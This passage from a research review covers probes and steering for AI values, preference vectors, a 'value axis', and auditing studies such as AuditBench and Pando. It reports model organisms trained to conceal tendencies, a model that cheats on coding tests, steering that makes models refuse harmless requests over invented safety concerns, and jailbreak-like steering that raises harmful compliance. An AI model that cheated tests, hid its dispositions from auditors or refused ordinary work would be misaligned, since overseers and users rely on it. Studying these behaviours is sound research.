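In an earlier version of the paper, which used six values and synthetic conflicts, Che and Wu studied priority hacking, Tang and colleagues' term for inventing a context that changes which value wins. Adding such a context to requests that Qwen2.5-7B had answered safely turned 11% to 17% of the responses into violations. Margins read from the start of the response predicted which responses would change with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.95, compared with 0.67 to 0.85 for a classifier that used only the wording of the prompt.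 The margins could not be used to detect whether a prompt contained a manipulative context, so they seem to track the effect of the manipulation and not its vocabulary.

### Steering with composed directions

Che and Wu also tested whether composed directions can change a response. Instead of adding a fixed amount to each activation, they set its reading along a direction u to a fixed value α at every token:

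h′ = h + (α − u·h)u.

With u = (0.6, 0.8), the activation (2, 1) has a reading of 2. Setting the reading to 5 adds 3u, or (1.8, 2.4), which gives (3.8, 3.4). Che and Wu set the reading this way at layer 12 of Qwen2.5-7B on plain requests, once to a positive number and once to its negative. The swing is the difference between the two average outcomes, so it can't exceed 200 points.

| Direction | Average swing over eight pairs |
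|---|---|
| Fitted to the pair's own labels | 59.0 |
| Composed from other pairs | 42.8 |
| Random | 3.2 |

The composed directions moved the outcome the intended way for all eight pairs, though only slightly for honesty against wellbeing. The responses were about as coherent as under a random direction, with scores of 85 and 88 out of 100. Che and Wu give no uncertainty intervals for the swings and note that some individual random directions also had large effects.

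A separate test on ten value pairs compared each pair's own direction with a single axis shared by all ten. The shared axis produced an average swing of 52.1 points, and the pairs' own directions produced 50.4. If a direction made for privacy and autonomy steers that conflict no better than the shared axis does, whatever is specific to privacy contributes little to the steering.

We can't treat the steering results as confirmation of the loadings used for prediction, because Che and Wu estimated the steering directions by a different method. Different methods can produce very different directions. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, three standard methods each produced a direction that cleanly separated the two outcomes, but the average cosines between these directions were 0.02, 0.07 and 0.30 in absolute value.

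### Conflicts between protective values

Che and Wu call honesty, harmlessness, privacy, fairness, non-manipulation and wellbeing protective values. They used the original ten pairs to predict which value would have the higher loading in each of six more pairs of these values, before collecting data on those six. This is a good test because they couldn't adjust the method to fit the results.

The method correctly placed non-manipulation above wellbeing in the two larger Qwen models, but it reversed the order of honesty and privacy, and also of fairness and privacy. In Qwen2.5-14B, it ordered honesty and privacy wrongly in 88% of random resamples of the requests.

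In the original ten pairs, privacy is paired only with autonomy, and fairness only with helpfulness. Because privacy has a single pair to match, the fit makes its loading exactly equal to autonomy's loading plus that pair's dot product. Any error in that one probe therefore carries over in full to every comparison between privacy and another value.

More pairs would reduce such errors, but a loading would still not measure how much priority the model gives a value. Every direction has length 1, so its dot product with the axis is a cosine, and a high loading for privacy means only that the privacy–autonomy direction lines up closely with the axis. Suppose the loadings place privacy 0.6 above autonomy and honesty 0.5 above it. The method then predicts that a higher reading favours privacy over honesty, but it has found only that the privacy–autonomy direction lies slightly closer to the axis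 than the honesty–autonomy direction. I see no reason why that small difference should determine which value a response favours when privacy and honesty conflict.

Adding the six new pairs helped some models more than others. Che and Wu resampled the requests 100 times and counted how often the order inferred from the other pairs matched the order from the pair's own labels. Guessing would match about 50 times:

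| Pair | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Mistral-7B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ten pairs | 97–100 | 100 | 99–100 | 100 | 100 |
| Non-manipulation and wellbeing | 91 | 81 | 97 | 81 | 100 |
| Honesty and privacy | 58 | 64 | 97 | 51 | excluded |
| Fairness and privacy | 39 | 55 | 89 | 56 | 67 |

### Refusal and willingness to help

Nine of the original ten pairs set another value against helpfulness or autonomy. In all five models, the directions for these nine pairs point the same way along the shared axis, with cosines of 0.33 to 0.65. For pairs of protective values, the cosines range from 0 to 0.32 in absolute value. A simple explanation is that the axis mostly represents how willing the model is to give users what they ask for. Such an axis would predict which value a response favours when privacy conflicts with autonomy, but would be of little use when privacy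 conflicts with fairness. Che and Wu found roughly this pattern, and they similarly describe the axis as a broad contrast with helpfulness or autonomy.

They checked a narrower version of this explanation, that the axis only detects refusals. They defined a refusal direction as the difference of means between refusals and other responses. In Qwen2.5-7B, the refusal direction had a cosine of 0.3 to 0.5 with the shared axis, and removing it from the readings left most of their predictive power. Alone, the refusal direction predicted outcomes less well than the composed directions, by 0.04 in Qwen2.5-3B, 0.07 in Qwen2.5-7B, 0.08 in Phi-4 and 0.15 in Qwen2.5-14B. The difference in Qwen2.5-3B, the smallest model, could be due to chance.

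So although a refusal direction alone achieves much of the predictive performance in the smaller models, the axis contains more than refusal. The Mistral results also support this. Mistral refused only 5 times in 15,160 responses, too few to compute a refusal direction, but the composed directions still predicted which value a response would favour, with an average AUROC plausibly between 0.70 and 0.79.

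The axis could still reflect willingness to help, because a model can be unwilling without refusing. For example, it can answer the question about the wasp nest with two vague tips and a recommendation to call pest control. To test this, researchers could score how fully a model's answers to harmless requests, such as cooking questions, do what the user asked, and remove the direction that predicts those scores. They could also try removing a preference vector, a direction fitted to predict which options a model prefers. If the readings still predicted which value a response favours, especially between two protective values, we would have much better evidence that the axis represents values.

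### Whose priority the activations reflect

When a system prompt tells a model to put privacy first and the response protects privacy, the priority came from whoever wrote the prompt. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han and colleagues found Schwartz's circle in the components that prompted and unprompted values share. They also examined what a prompt adds by giving models the same user queries with an empty system prompt and with one that prioritised a particular value. For each condition, they took the difference of means between responses that expressed the value and those that didn't.

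The prompted and unprompted directions for a value overlapped, but the prompted one contained something extra. On a six-point values questionnaire, steering Qwen2.5-7B raised scores by an average of 2.21 points with the prompted directions and 1.74 with the unprompted ones. After Han and colleagues removed the overlap, the prompted directions kept 73% of their effect and the unprompted ones kept 27%. In free-form answers, however, both kept about half, so the advantage of the prompted directions may be largely specific to questionnaires.

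Much of the extra part was shared across values. Subtracting the unprompted direction from the prompted one gave ten differences with an average cosine of 0.476. Steering Qwen2.5-7B along their mean raised the success rate of system prompts that encouraged harmful answers from 27% to 89% on one benchmark. It also improved compliance with instructions about grammatical gender in translation. The shared component therefore seems to concern following instructions in general.

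The way the researchers built the prompted directions partly explains this. When they prompt the model to express a value, the responses that express it are also the ones that follow the prompt, so the contrast with the other responses includes instruction-following as well as the value.

Che and Wu's design handles this better because it runs each request under both priorities, so a response that protects privacy obeys one instruction and disobeys the other. A direction that tracked only obedience would rank responses correctly under one instruction and backwards under the other, and its AUROC would average about 0.5. Obedience alone therefore can't explain the 0.69 to 0.81 on pairs without labels. It is a bigger concern for the 0.79 to 0.88 from readings taken before the response. Those figures pool the two instructions, so a reading scores higher if it reflects which value the prompt put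 first.

The plain prompts come closest to showing the model's own priorities. On these, Qwen2.5-7B favoured autonomy over privacy by an average of 71.5 points and helpfulness over honesty by 49.8, according to Kimi. If a company's prompt tells the model to put privacy first, the margin may favour privacy, but the model may not protect privacy for another company whose prompt lacks that instruction.

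Different kinds of instruction may also work through different directions. *Who is In Charge?* (2025) used probes at the last prompt token to read how a model would resolve conflicting instructions. The direction for conflicts between a system prompt and a user differed from the directions for conflicts between people with different social authority. Margins fitted to system prompts might therefore fail when, for instance, a user's message quotes an order from their boss.

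A model's activations can also contain its own position while its response follows someone else's. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) used forced choices to find which side of a question each model favoured, then gave the models requests from users who leaned one way or the other. On public policy questions, Ministral followed the user's lean almost perfectly, but a linear probe could still predict whether that lean matched Ministral's own side, with an accuracy of 0.88 against a baseline of 0.53. Che and Wu fit their directions to the model's responses, so a margin that predicted Ministral's responses well would follow the user's lean. Researchers could fit one probe to a model's choices without instructions and another to its responses under instructions, then compare both with the margin on prompts where the model's own priority differs from the instructed one.

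## Directions that track preference and directions that track confidence

Fitted utilities provide the score for each option that is needed to fit a probe to a model's own choices. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) computed utilities for 23 models and tested whether linear probes could recover them from activations. A successful probe may be detecting how much the model prefers an option, or only what the option is about.

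### Utilities from forced choices

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 outcomes as short sentences, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed a model two outcomes at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders and pooled the answers.

Instead of the logistic model described earlier, they used a Thurstonian one, in which an outcome's utility varies from one choice to the next with mean μ and variance σ²:

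P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)).

Φ(z) is the chance that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below z. If the means are 1 apart and each variance is 0.5, the square root of the summed variances is 1, and the model should pick the better outcome 84% of the time. If each variance is 2, the square root is 2 and the probability drops to 69%. The variances let the fit describe outcomes that a model chooses inconsistently.

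The fit improved with size. In the largest models, preferences were circular in fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes.

Mazeika and colleagues gave the model one outcome at a time and trained linear probes to predict that outcome's utility from the activations. The probes were more accurate in deeper layers and in larger models, and in the largest models they predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. They concluded that the models contain representations of utility.

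A probe can be accurate even if the model doesn't compute a utility or use one to choose. One of the 500 outcomes is an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth, and a probe that detected disasters would correctly give it a low score. Mazeika and colleagues also found that models' utilities become more similar as the models get larger, so a probe on one model's activations might predict another model's choices fairly well.

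### A probe fitted to choices between tasks

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, designed their tests around this problem by replacing states of the world with tasks. The model picks one of two tasks and completes it, so its choice at least has a consequence within the conversation.

They drew 6,000 tasks from real chats, everyday instructions, competition maths, harmful requests and requests that put values in conflict. After fitting a utility for each task, they ran each task through the model alone and recorded the activation x at the end of the user's message. The probe predicts the utility as

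û = w·x + b,

and they call the weights w the preference vector. They fitted it on 4,000 tasks, used another 1,000 to decide how strongly to penalise large weights, and kept the last 1,000 for testing.

Suppose a model likes most maths problems and dislikes most harmful requests. A probe that detects only the topic would predict utilities well, even though it doesn't detect preference. To distinguish it from a probe that does, researchers need cases where detecting the topic isn't enough to predict utility, such as a topic absent from the probe's training data or a maths problem the model has come to dislike.

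### Predicting preferences for new tasks

The probe's predictions correlated strongly with the utilities of new tasks, including tasks from topics that Gilg and colleagues had left out of the fitting:

| Model | New tasks | Tasks from a left-out topic |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Qwen-3.5-122B | 0.94 | 0.87 |

For the second column, they fitted the probe on 13 of the 14 topics, applied it to the remaining one, repeated this for every topic, and pooled the predictions. Because of the pooling, some of the correlation reflects differences between topics rather than preferences within them.

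They compared the probe with a text-only baseline, a second linear probe trained to predict the same utilities from Qwen3-Embedding-8B's embeddings of the same tasks. The probes on both chat models did better than this baseline, with a larger lead on held-out topics. This is encouraging but not decisive, since a much larger model could also just understand each task more fully.

A further experiment on Gemma separates topic from preference more directly. Gilg and colleagues removed the preference vector from the activations, fitted a new probe to what remained, and repeated the process. The later probes did almost as well as the first on new tasks from familiar topics, but performance on left-out topics fell sharply after the first removal. The later probes must therefore have relied on topic-specific features, while the preference vector contains most of what carries over between topics.

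The probe also gave higher scores to true statements than to false ones, with average gaps of 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.27 in Qwen. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, these gaps correspond to AUROCs of about 0.91 and 0.82. But the text-only baseline was competitive on this test too, so this result doesn't help separate preference from content.

### When the same task becomes more or less attractive

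If the task stays the same and the model's preference for it changes, a probe that detects only the task's content should give the same score. Gilg and colleagues put sentences such as "You adore cheese" or "You hate cheese" before the tasks. On tasks about cheese, changes in the probe's score correlated with changes in the model's choices at about 0.95.

A probe could partly achieve this by matching words, since "cheese" appears in both the prompt and the task. In a harder version, the prompt said that the model loves cheese and finds maths tedious, or the reverse, and the tasks combined the two, as in a maths problem about cheese. The prompt didn't specify which preference should take priority. The correlation was still 0.88, so the probe tracked how the model resolved the conflict.

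The most striking test used a persona, a character that the prompt tells the model to play. The "evil" persona enjoys cruelty and finds constructive work disgusting. Gilg and colleagues took 500 harmful requests, paired each with a harmless request on the same topic, and supplied a response that carried out the request. They read the probe at the end of that response. These are Gemma's average scores for the harmful version minus the harmless one:

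| Probe | No persona | Evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| Preference vector | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Text-only baseline | −3.23 | −1.01 |

With no persona, both probes score harmful tasks lower. Under the evil persona, the preference vector scores them higher, but the baseline still scores them lower. A persona that doesn't prefer harm weakens the effect without reversing it, so a persona prompt alone isn't enough to cause the reversal.

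The baseline also moved in the evil persona's direction, by 2.2 points compared with the preference vector's 5.7. In a similar test with true and false statements, an instruction to lie did reverse the baseline's scores. The text of the conversation can therefore be enough to produce a reversal, so a reversal alone doesn't prove that a probe reads preference. The evidence that the preference vector does so is the difference between its results and the baseline's.

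The scores reversed only in Gemma, and only at the end of a response. At the end of the user's request in Gemma, and at both points in Qwen, the gap between harmful and harmless tasks shrank but did not change sign. A direction that tracks whether the response fits the persona's instructions would also reverse at the end of a response, because by then the model has either done what the persona wants or failed to.

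Readings taken before any response give weaker support. The evil persona's utilities correlated at −0.15 with those of the model's default assistant persona. The probe fitted to the default persona still predicted the evil persona's utilities with a correlation of +0.24, so its predictions didn't just reproduce the default preferences. But that correlation accounts for only about 6% of the variation.

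Gilg and colleagues repeated this with every combination of seven personas, and the probe's correlation was always higher than the correlation between the two personas' utilities. But the probes stayed biased towards the persona they were fitted to. When a probe fitted to one non-default persona was applied to another, its predictions correlated at 0.67 with the preferences of the original persona and only 0.43 with those of the persona the model was playing. A probe used this way on an unfamiliar persona would therefore mostly predict the original persona's preferences.

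The seven probes had an average cosine of only 0.09 with one another, which seems to conflict with this overlap. Gilg and colleagues attribute the low figure to networks having many interchangeable weights. Another, simpler explanation is that probes with a low cosine can still give correlated readings, as with the moral and grammar directions. Suppose two entries of the activations are uncorrelated, with variances of 1 and 100. The probes (1, 0.2) and (−1, 0.2) have an ordinary cosine of −0.92, but their readings correlate at +0.6 because both give the same weight to the entry that varies most.

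Personas trained into a model's weights are harder to read. On Llama-3.1-8B, a probe fitted to the ordinary assistant beat the same baseline for all 11 personas that other researchers had trained this way. But when Gilg and colleagues trained Qwen-3.5-122B to be sadistic, the original probe's predictions correlated at −0.10 with the new preferences. A probe fitted to the sadistic version reached 0.71, so the model's activations did contain its preferences, but in a form that the original probe missed. This matters because a developer would want such a probe to detect fine-tuning that changes a model's values.

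### Controlling the choice

To test whether the vector affects choices, Gilg and colleagues added it to the activations over one task's text and subtracted it over the other's. They set its strength as a percentage of the average activation norm. In Gemma's layer 23, moving from −6% to +6% raised the chance of choosing the favoured task from about 1% to 99%. The vector also shifted choices between harmful and harmless tasks, while a random vector of the same size had no effect.

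Changing only one task had about half the effect. When both tasks were harmless, subtracting the vector could make the model avoid a task almost completely, but adding it made the model only slightly more likely to choose it. Gilg and colleagues suggest that the model already rates most harmless tasks highly, which leaves little room to raise the ratings.

Steering also worked under every persona tested. It could make the evil persona pick the harmless task, which is good evidence that the vector doesn't just strengthen obedience to the persona prompt. If it did, adding it to either task should have pushed the choice towards harm.

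In Qwen, the vector predicts preferences better than in Gemma but barely controls them. At 5% strength, it changed the chance of choosing the favoured task by at most 6 percentage points, compared with 94 in Gemma, and much larger pushes didn't increase the effect. The pilot used only ten pairs of tasks. Gilg and colleagues suspect this is because of Qwen's design, which sends each token through a few of many specialised sub-networks. The evidence of control therefore comes only from Gemma.

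Ablation complicates the Gemma result too, because the model can choose without the vector. Removing the vector from every token left 98% to 99% of choices unchanged, while removing a random direction left only 75% to 96% unchanged. One possible reason is that Gemma's activations normally have a very small component along the vector, even smaller than along a random direction. Ablation would then remove almost nothing, while steering would add far more than the model ever produces normally. Gilg and colleagues could check this by comparing the amount that steering adds with how much the activations normally vary along the vector.

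The vector changes more than choices between tasks. Adding it at 5% strength in Gemma raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%, and subtracting it made the model refuse some harmless requests over invented safety concerns. These effects look much like those of a general willingness to help, which may also explain Che and Wu's priority margins. But willingness can't fully explain them, because strong positive steering also made Gemma turn down some ordinary work as beneath it.

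### A direction for being on the right track

*The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) uses "value" in a different sense, taken from reinforcement learning, where the value of a situation is the reward an agent can expect from that point on. A chess position has a high value if the player is likely to win from it, whether or not the player enjoys chess. Jiang and colleagues looked for a direction in Qwen3-8B that tracks how likely the model's current approach is to succeed.

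Jiang and colleagues built the value axis from 300 guessing games. In each game, a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the player's turns, so the researchers could control when the player discovered the rule. They took the first paragraph after the discovery and split it at the word or symbol that satisfies the rule. In "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it", the dash satisfies the rule, so success is assured for the rest of the paragraph. The value axis is the average activation after the split minus the average before it.

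On 25 new rules, the axis separated text after the successful word from text before it with an AUROC above 0.95. Because the later text is always further into the paragraph, a direction that tracked only position would also do well on this test. Applying the axis to the two halves of paragraphs that never satisfy the rule would show how much position contributes.

Position can't easily explain the results from other tasks. Jiang and colleagues had Qwen solve competition maths problems and then asked it whether its answer was correct. Readings taken just before it replied predicted whether it was usually confident, with an AUROC above 0.75. About 35% of the solutions contained a phrase that suggests backtracking, such as "Wait" or "Let me reconsider". These solutions had lower readings on average, even compared with others of the same length, and the reading dropped sharply just before the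 phrase.

Steering gave matching results. Pushing the activations towards high value made Qwen backtrack less and say more often that its answer was correct, while pushing towards low value did the opposite. The effect reversed when Qwen was asked whether its answer was *incorrect*, so the axis doesn't merely make "yes" more likely. Positive steering also produced shorter code with fewer comments.

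The results for code fit the interpretation less well. Working programs generally had higher readings than damaged versions of the same programs. But the gap was larger when Jiang and colleagues replaced the variable names with single letters (0.69 standard deviations) than when they introduced bugs or syntax errors. Renaming variables consistently doesn't stop a program from working, so here the axis seems to respond more to how normal the code looks than to whether it will run correctly.

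### Why the value axis doesn't measure preference

Jiang and colleagues also tested how preference training affects the axis. They trained 50 copies of Qwen, each to pick one particular word, such as "accordion", from a short list. They placed each word from a list in the assistant's reply and checked which had the highest reading on the axis. The trained word came first in 21% of trials before training, which is about chance, and in 36.2% afterwards.

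So training a preference does raise activation along the axis, and it also affects other behaviour. When Jiang and colleagues told the trained models to use their favourite word in variable names, the models wrote fewer comments in their code, much as they did under positive steering.

However, the axis is a poor measure of preference. The trained models picked the right word 88% of the time, but another word had the highest reading in almost two thirds of trials, so using the readings to guess which word a model preferred would usually give the wrong answer.

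The location of the effect helps explain this. For ten of the trained models, Jiang and colleagues compared readings of the word in the user's list with readings of the same word in the assistant's reply. They also built a second direction, the boundary axis, by contrasting the first paragraph after positive feedback with the one before that feedback. For the steering test, they pushed the activations of one word in the user's list and measured how often the untrained model then picked it:

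| Test | Value axis | Boundary axis |
|---|---|---|
| Trained word has the highest reading in the user's list | 19.3% before training, 20.2% after | rises |
| Trained word has the highest reading in the reply | 24.1% before training, 35.9% after | rises |
| Model picks the word after positive steering in the user's list | no increase | from 37.7% to 44.1% |

Raising a word's reading on the value axis in the user's list did not make the model choose that word more often, as it should have if the axis measured how attractive a word is. The highest rate, about 38%, came with almost no steering, and pushing in either direction lowered it. Expected success explains this better, because the model hasn't attempted anything while it is reading the list and so has no attempt to be confident about. The boundary axis did raise the rate in the same model with the same words, so the method of steering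 can't explain the failure.

Gemma's preference vector also changes choices when researchers add it to an option in the prompt, so it behaves more like the boundary axis. The effect sizes aren't comparable because the models, options and steering strengths all differ.

A model can expect to succeed at something it would rather not do, or prefer a task that it is likely to fail. In a large collection of chat prompts, Qwen's readings were highest on requests to extract facts from a document in a fixed format. Its lowest readings included "is Taiwan China?" and a request for a one-paragraph synopsis of *Swan Lake*. The first might suggest disapproval, but the second is much more likely to reflect the lack of a clear standard of success for open-ended requests than a dislike of the subject.

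Jiang and colleagues suggest that the axis could help auditors measure a model's goals without relying on the model's own account of them. That seems possible if the auditor already knows what the model is trying to do. But the sales assistant that lies about warranties could have a high reading as it tells the lie, because the lie is likely to close the sale. An auditor who mistook expected success for approval could then conclude that the assistant considers lying good.

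To compare the two directions directly, researchers could fit both in one model and apply them to tasks that the model often chooses but fails, and to tasks that it avoids but completes easily. The preference vector should score the first kind of task higher, and the value axis should score the second kind higher.

### Whether choices predict other behaviour

A preference probe could predict a model's forced choices perfectly without predicting how the model behaves. The sales assistant could choose "the customer gets an accurate answer" over "the sale goes through" in every forced choice and still mislead the next customer. A probe fitted to those choices would indicate a strong preference for accuracy.

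In one check of this kind, Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. But these are still questions about preferences, just without answer choices labeled A and B.

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, ranked 72 entities by how often each of five leading models preferred them in paired choices. They then gave the models other tasks in separate conversations. The rankings almost perfectly predicted which entity a model would recommend for a donation, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. Models also refused to give donation advice more often when the entities ranked lower, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83.

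The donation result is less impressive than it looks, because asking which entity a user should support is close to asking which one the model prefers. The prompt also told the model that the decision was subjective. The refusals are better evidence because nothing in the prompt encouraged the model to treat entities differently.

Preferences had much less influence on how well the models worked. Slama and colleagues told them that correct answers to reading questions would earn money for a particular entity. Two models were slightly more accurate for entities they preferred, one tended to be less accurate for them, and two showed no significant relationship. On longer tasks that required the models to use tools, preferences made no detectable difference.

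Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested effort more directly. They fitted utilities for seven models using the same method as Mazeika and colleagues, and the utilities predicted 94% of new choices. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a competition. The prompt promised that if the entry won, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome, which came from either the top or the bottom third of that model's ranking. Three other models judged pairs of entries without seeing the promised outcomes. Zhou and Ackerman used similar comparisons to check that the prompt could affect quality at all:

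| First version | Second version | First version judged better |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome | Dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Instruction to make a great effort | No such instruction | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer | "Skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

A preferred outcome made no reliable difference for any model on any task. The second row rules out the explanation that the models were already doing their best or that the judges couldn't notice improvements. The last row shows that the models considered what the sponsor would fund, at least when it was something their training had probably taught them to avoid.

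The uncertainty interval for the first row runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so a small effect is possible, but it would have to be far smaller than the effect of telling the model to try harder. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices aren't evidence that a model will work towards the outcomes it chooses. Their experiment supports this well for the quality of written work.

*Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports results that seem to differ from Zhou and Ackerman's. It finds that models choose the tasks they rate as more motivating, and that these ratings correlate strongly with both performance and effort. But the study compares different tasks, and a model might rate a task as motivating because it expects to do it well, in which case the rating reflects confidence more than preference. Zhou and Ackerman avoid this problem by keeping the task the same and changing only what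 happens if the model succeeds.

There is better evidence for an effect on persistence. In an exploratory experiment in *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) told models to send a small amount of Bitcoin to a named recipient, using a tool that always returned an error, and counted how many times each model tried before giving up. Separately, they asked the models to rate donations to each recipient from 0 to 100. The ratings correlated with the number of attempts at 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With at most 17 recipients per model, the lowest correlation could plausibly be due to chance, but all three are positive.

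This is consistent with the writing experiment. Each retry of a failed payment is a small decision about whether to go on, which is more like making a choice or refusing than like writing a better essay. The payment also goes straight to the recipient, whereas the sponsor's money depended on winning a competition. Together, the studies suggest that measured preferences affect what a model recommends, refuses and gives up on, but have little effect on the quality of its work.

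In another experiment, Betley and colleagues asked models to pick at random between two leisure activities for a group of friends. Several models leaned towards the activities they had rated highly for themselves, but Claude Opus 4.8's picks followed its ratings of what would be good for the user more closely than its ratings of what it liked. A forced choice doesn't show which of these motives produced it, and researchers would interpret a probe fitted to the choices as measuring preference in either case.

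How much weight a model gives to different concerns also depends on the setting. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared standard one-off decisions, of the kind economists use to measure people's preferences, with choices in strategic games. Models put more weight on their partner's payoff and on the environment in the one-off decisions than in the games. A probe fitted to the one-off decisions would therefore overstate how much those concerns count in strategic games.

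Gilg and colleagues' task choices are a better target than choices between imagined states of the world, because the model has to carry out the task it picks. Their steering results also match the behavioural studies, since the vector changes both choices and refusals. We don't know whether it affects persistence or the quality of the work, and the failing payment would be a convenient test. If a model tried the payment more often when the vector was added to the recipient's name, a direction fitted only to choices would have predicted a kind of effort.

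The preference vector also depends on which tasks the researchers offered. When Gilg and colleagues left out the everyday instructions and refitted everything, the remaining tasks kept nearly the same utilities, with a correlation of 0.93, but the new vector had a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with the original.

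## Audits that compare internal tools with questioning the model

A preference vector measures something the researcher chose in advance, but an auditor often has to find out what a model is disposed to do without knowing what to look for. The auditor can question the model, examine its weights and activations, or do both. Researchers compare these approaches in auditing experiments. They train a model to have a hidden tendency, give it to an investigator who doesn't know what the tendency is, and count how often the investigator identifies it with and without a particular tool. They call such a model a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people. The researchers know the right answer because they chose the tendency, whereas nobody knows the right answer for an ordinary model's values.

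### AuditBench

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 of these models from Llama 3.3 70B, with 14 different tendencies. Some tendencies resemble values. One makes the model care strongly about animals and withhold information from users who might harm them, another makes it lean towards Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third makes it sceptical of laws on AI. Others are habits, such as becoming more upbeat as a conversation goes on.

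The researchers implanted each tendency in two ways. They trained half of the models on 3,000 chats in which the assistant shows the tendency, mixed with 3,000 ordinary chats. They trained the other half on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which a model called PRISM-4 showed the tendency. Many models then disclosed their tendency when asked, so the researchers trained them further not to, using a weaker method on one copy of each model and a stronger method on another. During the audits, a system prompt identified every model as PRISM-4 but didn't mention the tendency.

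The investigator was a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the audited model and set its system prompt, and in most runs it had one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if a judge model rated any of them correct. The researchers repeated this 16 times for every audited model and tool.

Three of the tools changed the text that the model continued. In text completion, the model continued plain text without a chat format. In user persona sampling, it wrote the user's next message. In prefilling, the investigator wrote the opening words of the model's reply. Each also had a version in which a helper model wrote many varied prompts and collected the results. A fourth questioning tool supplied transcripts from Petri, a program that runs test conversations automatically.

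The internal tools included sparse autoencoders, two kinds of steering, the logit lens and activation oracles. The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix to a middle-layer activation to see which words it makes most likely. Activation oracles are models trained to answer questions about an activation in plain language.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with helper | 58.0% |
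| User persona sampling, with helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with helper | 51.6% |
| The same three without helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering (internal) | 22.3% |

The investigator did best with tools that only let it question the model, but it needed the helper's assistance to use them well. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the investigator never tried it. When it could choose the opening words of a reply, it often chose words the model would probably have said anyway.

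Honesty steering hurt the audits most. The steered models often confessed to misbehaviour they hadn't engaged in, and the investigator followed these false leads. So steering with a direction derived by contrasting honest and dishonest text didn't make the models' statements about themselves true.

Even when an internal tool produced relevant evidence, the investigator could miss its significance. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes only the given tests. Its sparse autoencoder features included one for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never found the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a tool-to-agent gap. The gap also affects tools that question the model. The Petri summaries directly described one model's rising enthusiasm, but the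 investigator mistook it for flattery.

The comparison isn't quite even, because the helper wrote varied prompts and could take hints from the investigator, while the sparse autoencoders, logit lens and activation oracles read activations from 50 generic prompts. A preference for Russia's interests that appears only in policy discussions may leave little trace in those activations. Running the internal tools on the helper's prompts would show how much of the gap comes from better prompts rather than the kind of access.

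### How the training method changed the result

The internal tools helped on one kind of model and hurt on two others:

| Tendency learned from | Training against confession | Average change with internal tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | weaker | +6.7 points |
| Chats | weaker | less than 1 point |
| Documents | stronger | −3.5 points |
| Chats | stronger | −3.8 points |

Averaged over all four kinds, the five internal tools made almost no difference. Much of this is due to honesty steering, since the other four tools gained roughly 3 points on average. Text completion with a helper gained 22.5 points.

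That gain was also very uneven. Text completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs on the document-trained models with weaker training against confession and 82.6% on those with stronger training. The overall rate was 58%, so the rate on the chat-trained models must have averaged only about 31%. The obvious explanation is that a model trained on plain documents tends to produce similar documents when it continues plain text. In that case, text completion is partly recovering the training data, which is useful in an audit but doesn't require detecting a disposition.

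No tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points on the hardest models, which learned from chats and had the stronger training. The researchers had tuned their tools on 12 models that all had the weaker training, which may partly explain the failure.

The tests for scepticism about AI laws show how a result on an easy model can mislead. On the document-trained version with weaker training, prefilling and text completion with a helper each found the tendency in 15 of 16 runs without reading any activations. Activation oracles found it in 14 runs, sparse autoencoders in 8 and ordinary chat in 1. A report that compared sparse autoencoders only with ordinary chat would make internal tools look successful.

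### When better questioning looks like a better tool

Suppose a model secretly favours one brand of phone and says so whenever a user asks why it made a recommendation. An investigator who finds the bias with a probe hasn't shown that the probe was needed. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, call this the elicitation confounder, and they give a limit on how much an internal tool can add:

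0 ≤ Acc(D, V, W) − Acc(D, V) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X)).

D is the set of questions and answers the investigator has seen, V is the model's explanation of itself, and W is the tool's output. Acc is the best accuracy anyone could reach in predicting the model's answer Y to a new input X. I is the amount of information W adds about Y for someone who already has D, V and X. If I is zero, the tool can't improve Acc. If I is 0.02 nats, the tool can raise Acc by at most √0.01, or 10 percentage points. This limit applies to a perfect predictor, so a real investigator can still benefit from a tool that only repeats something they overlooked in the answers.

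To control what questioning could reveal, the researchers trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. Each input has ten fields, and the rule uses one to four of them. In one example, the model decides to violate a safety policy if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70.

The models came in three versions:

- Faithful models learned to state the rule they actually follow.
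- Models without explanations learned only to answer yes or no.
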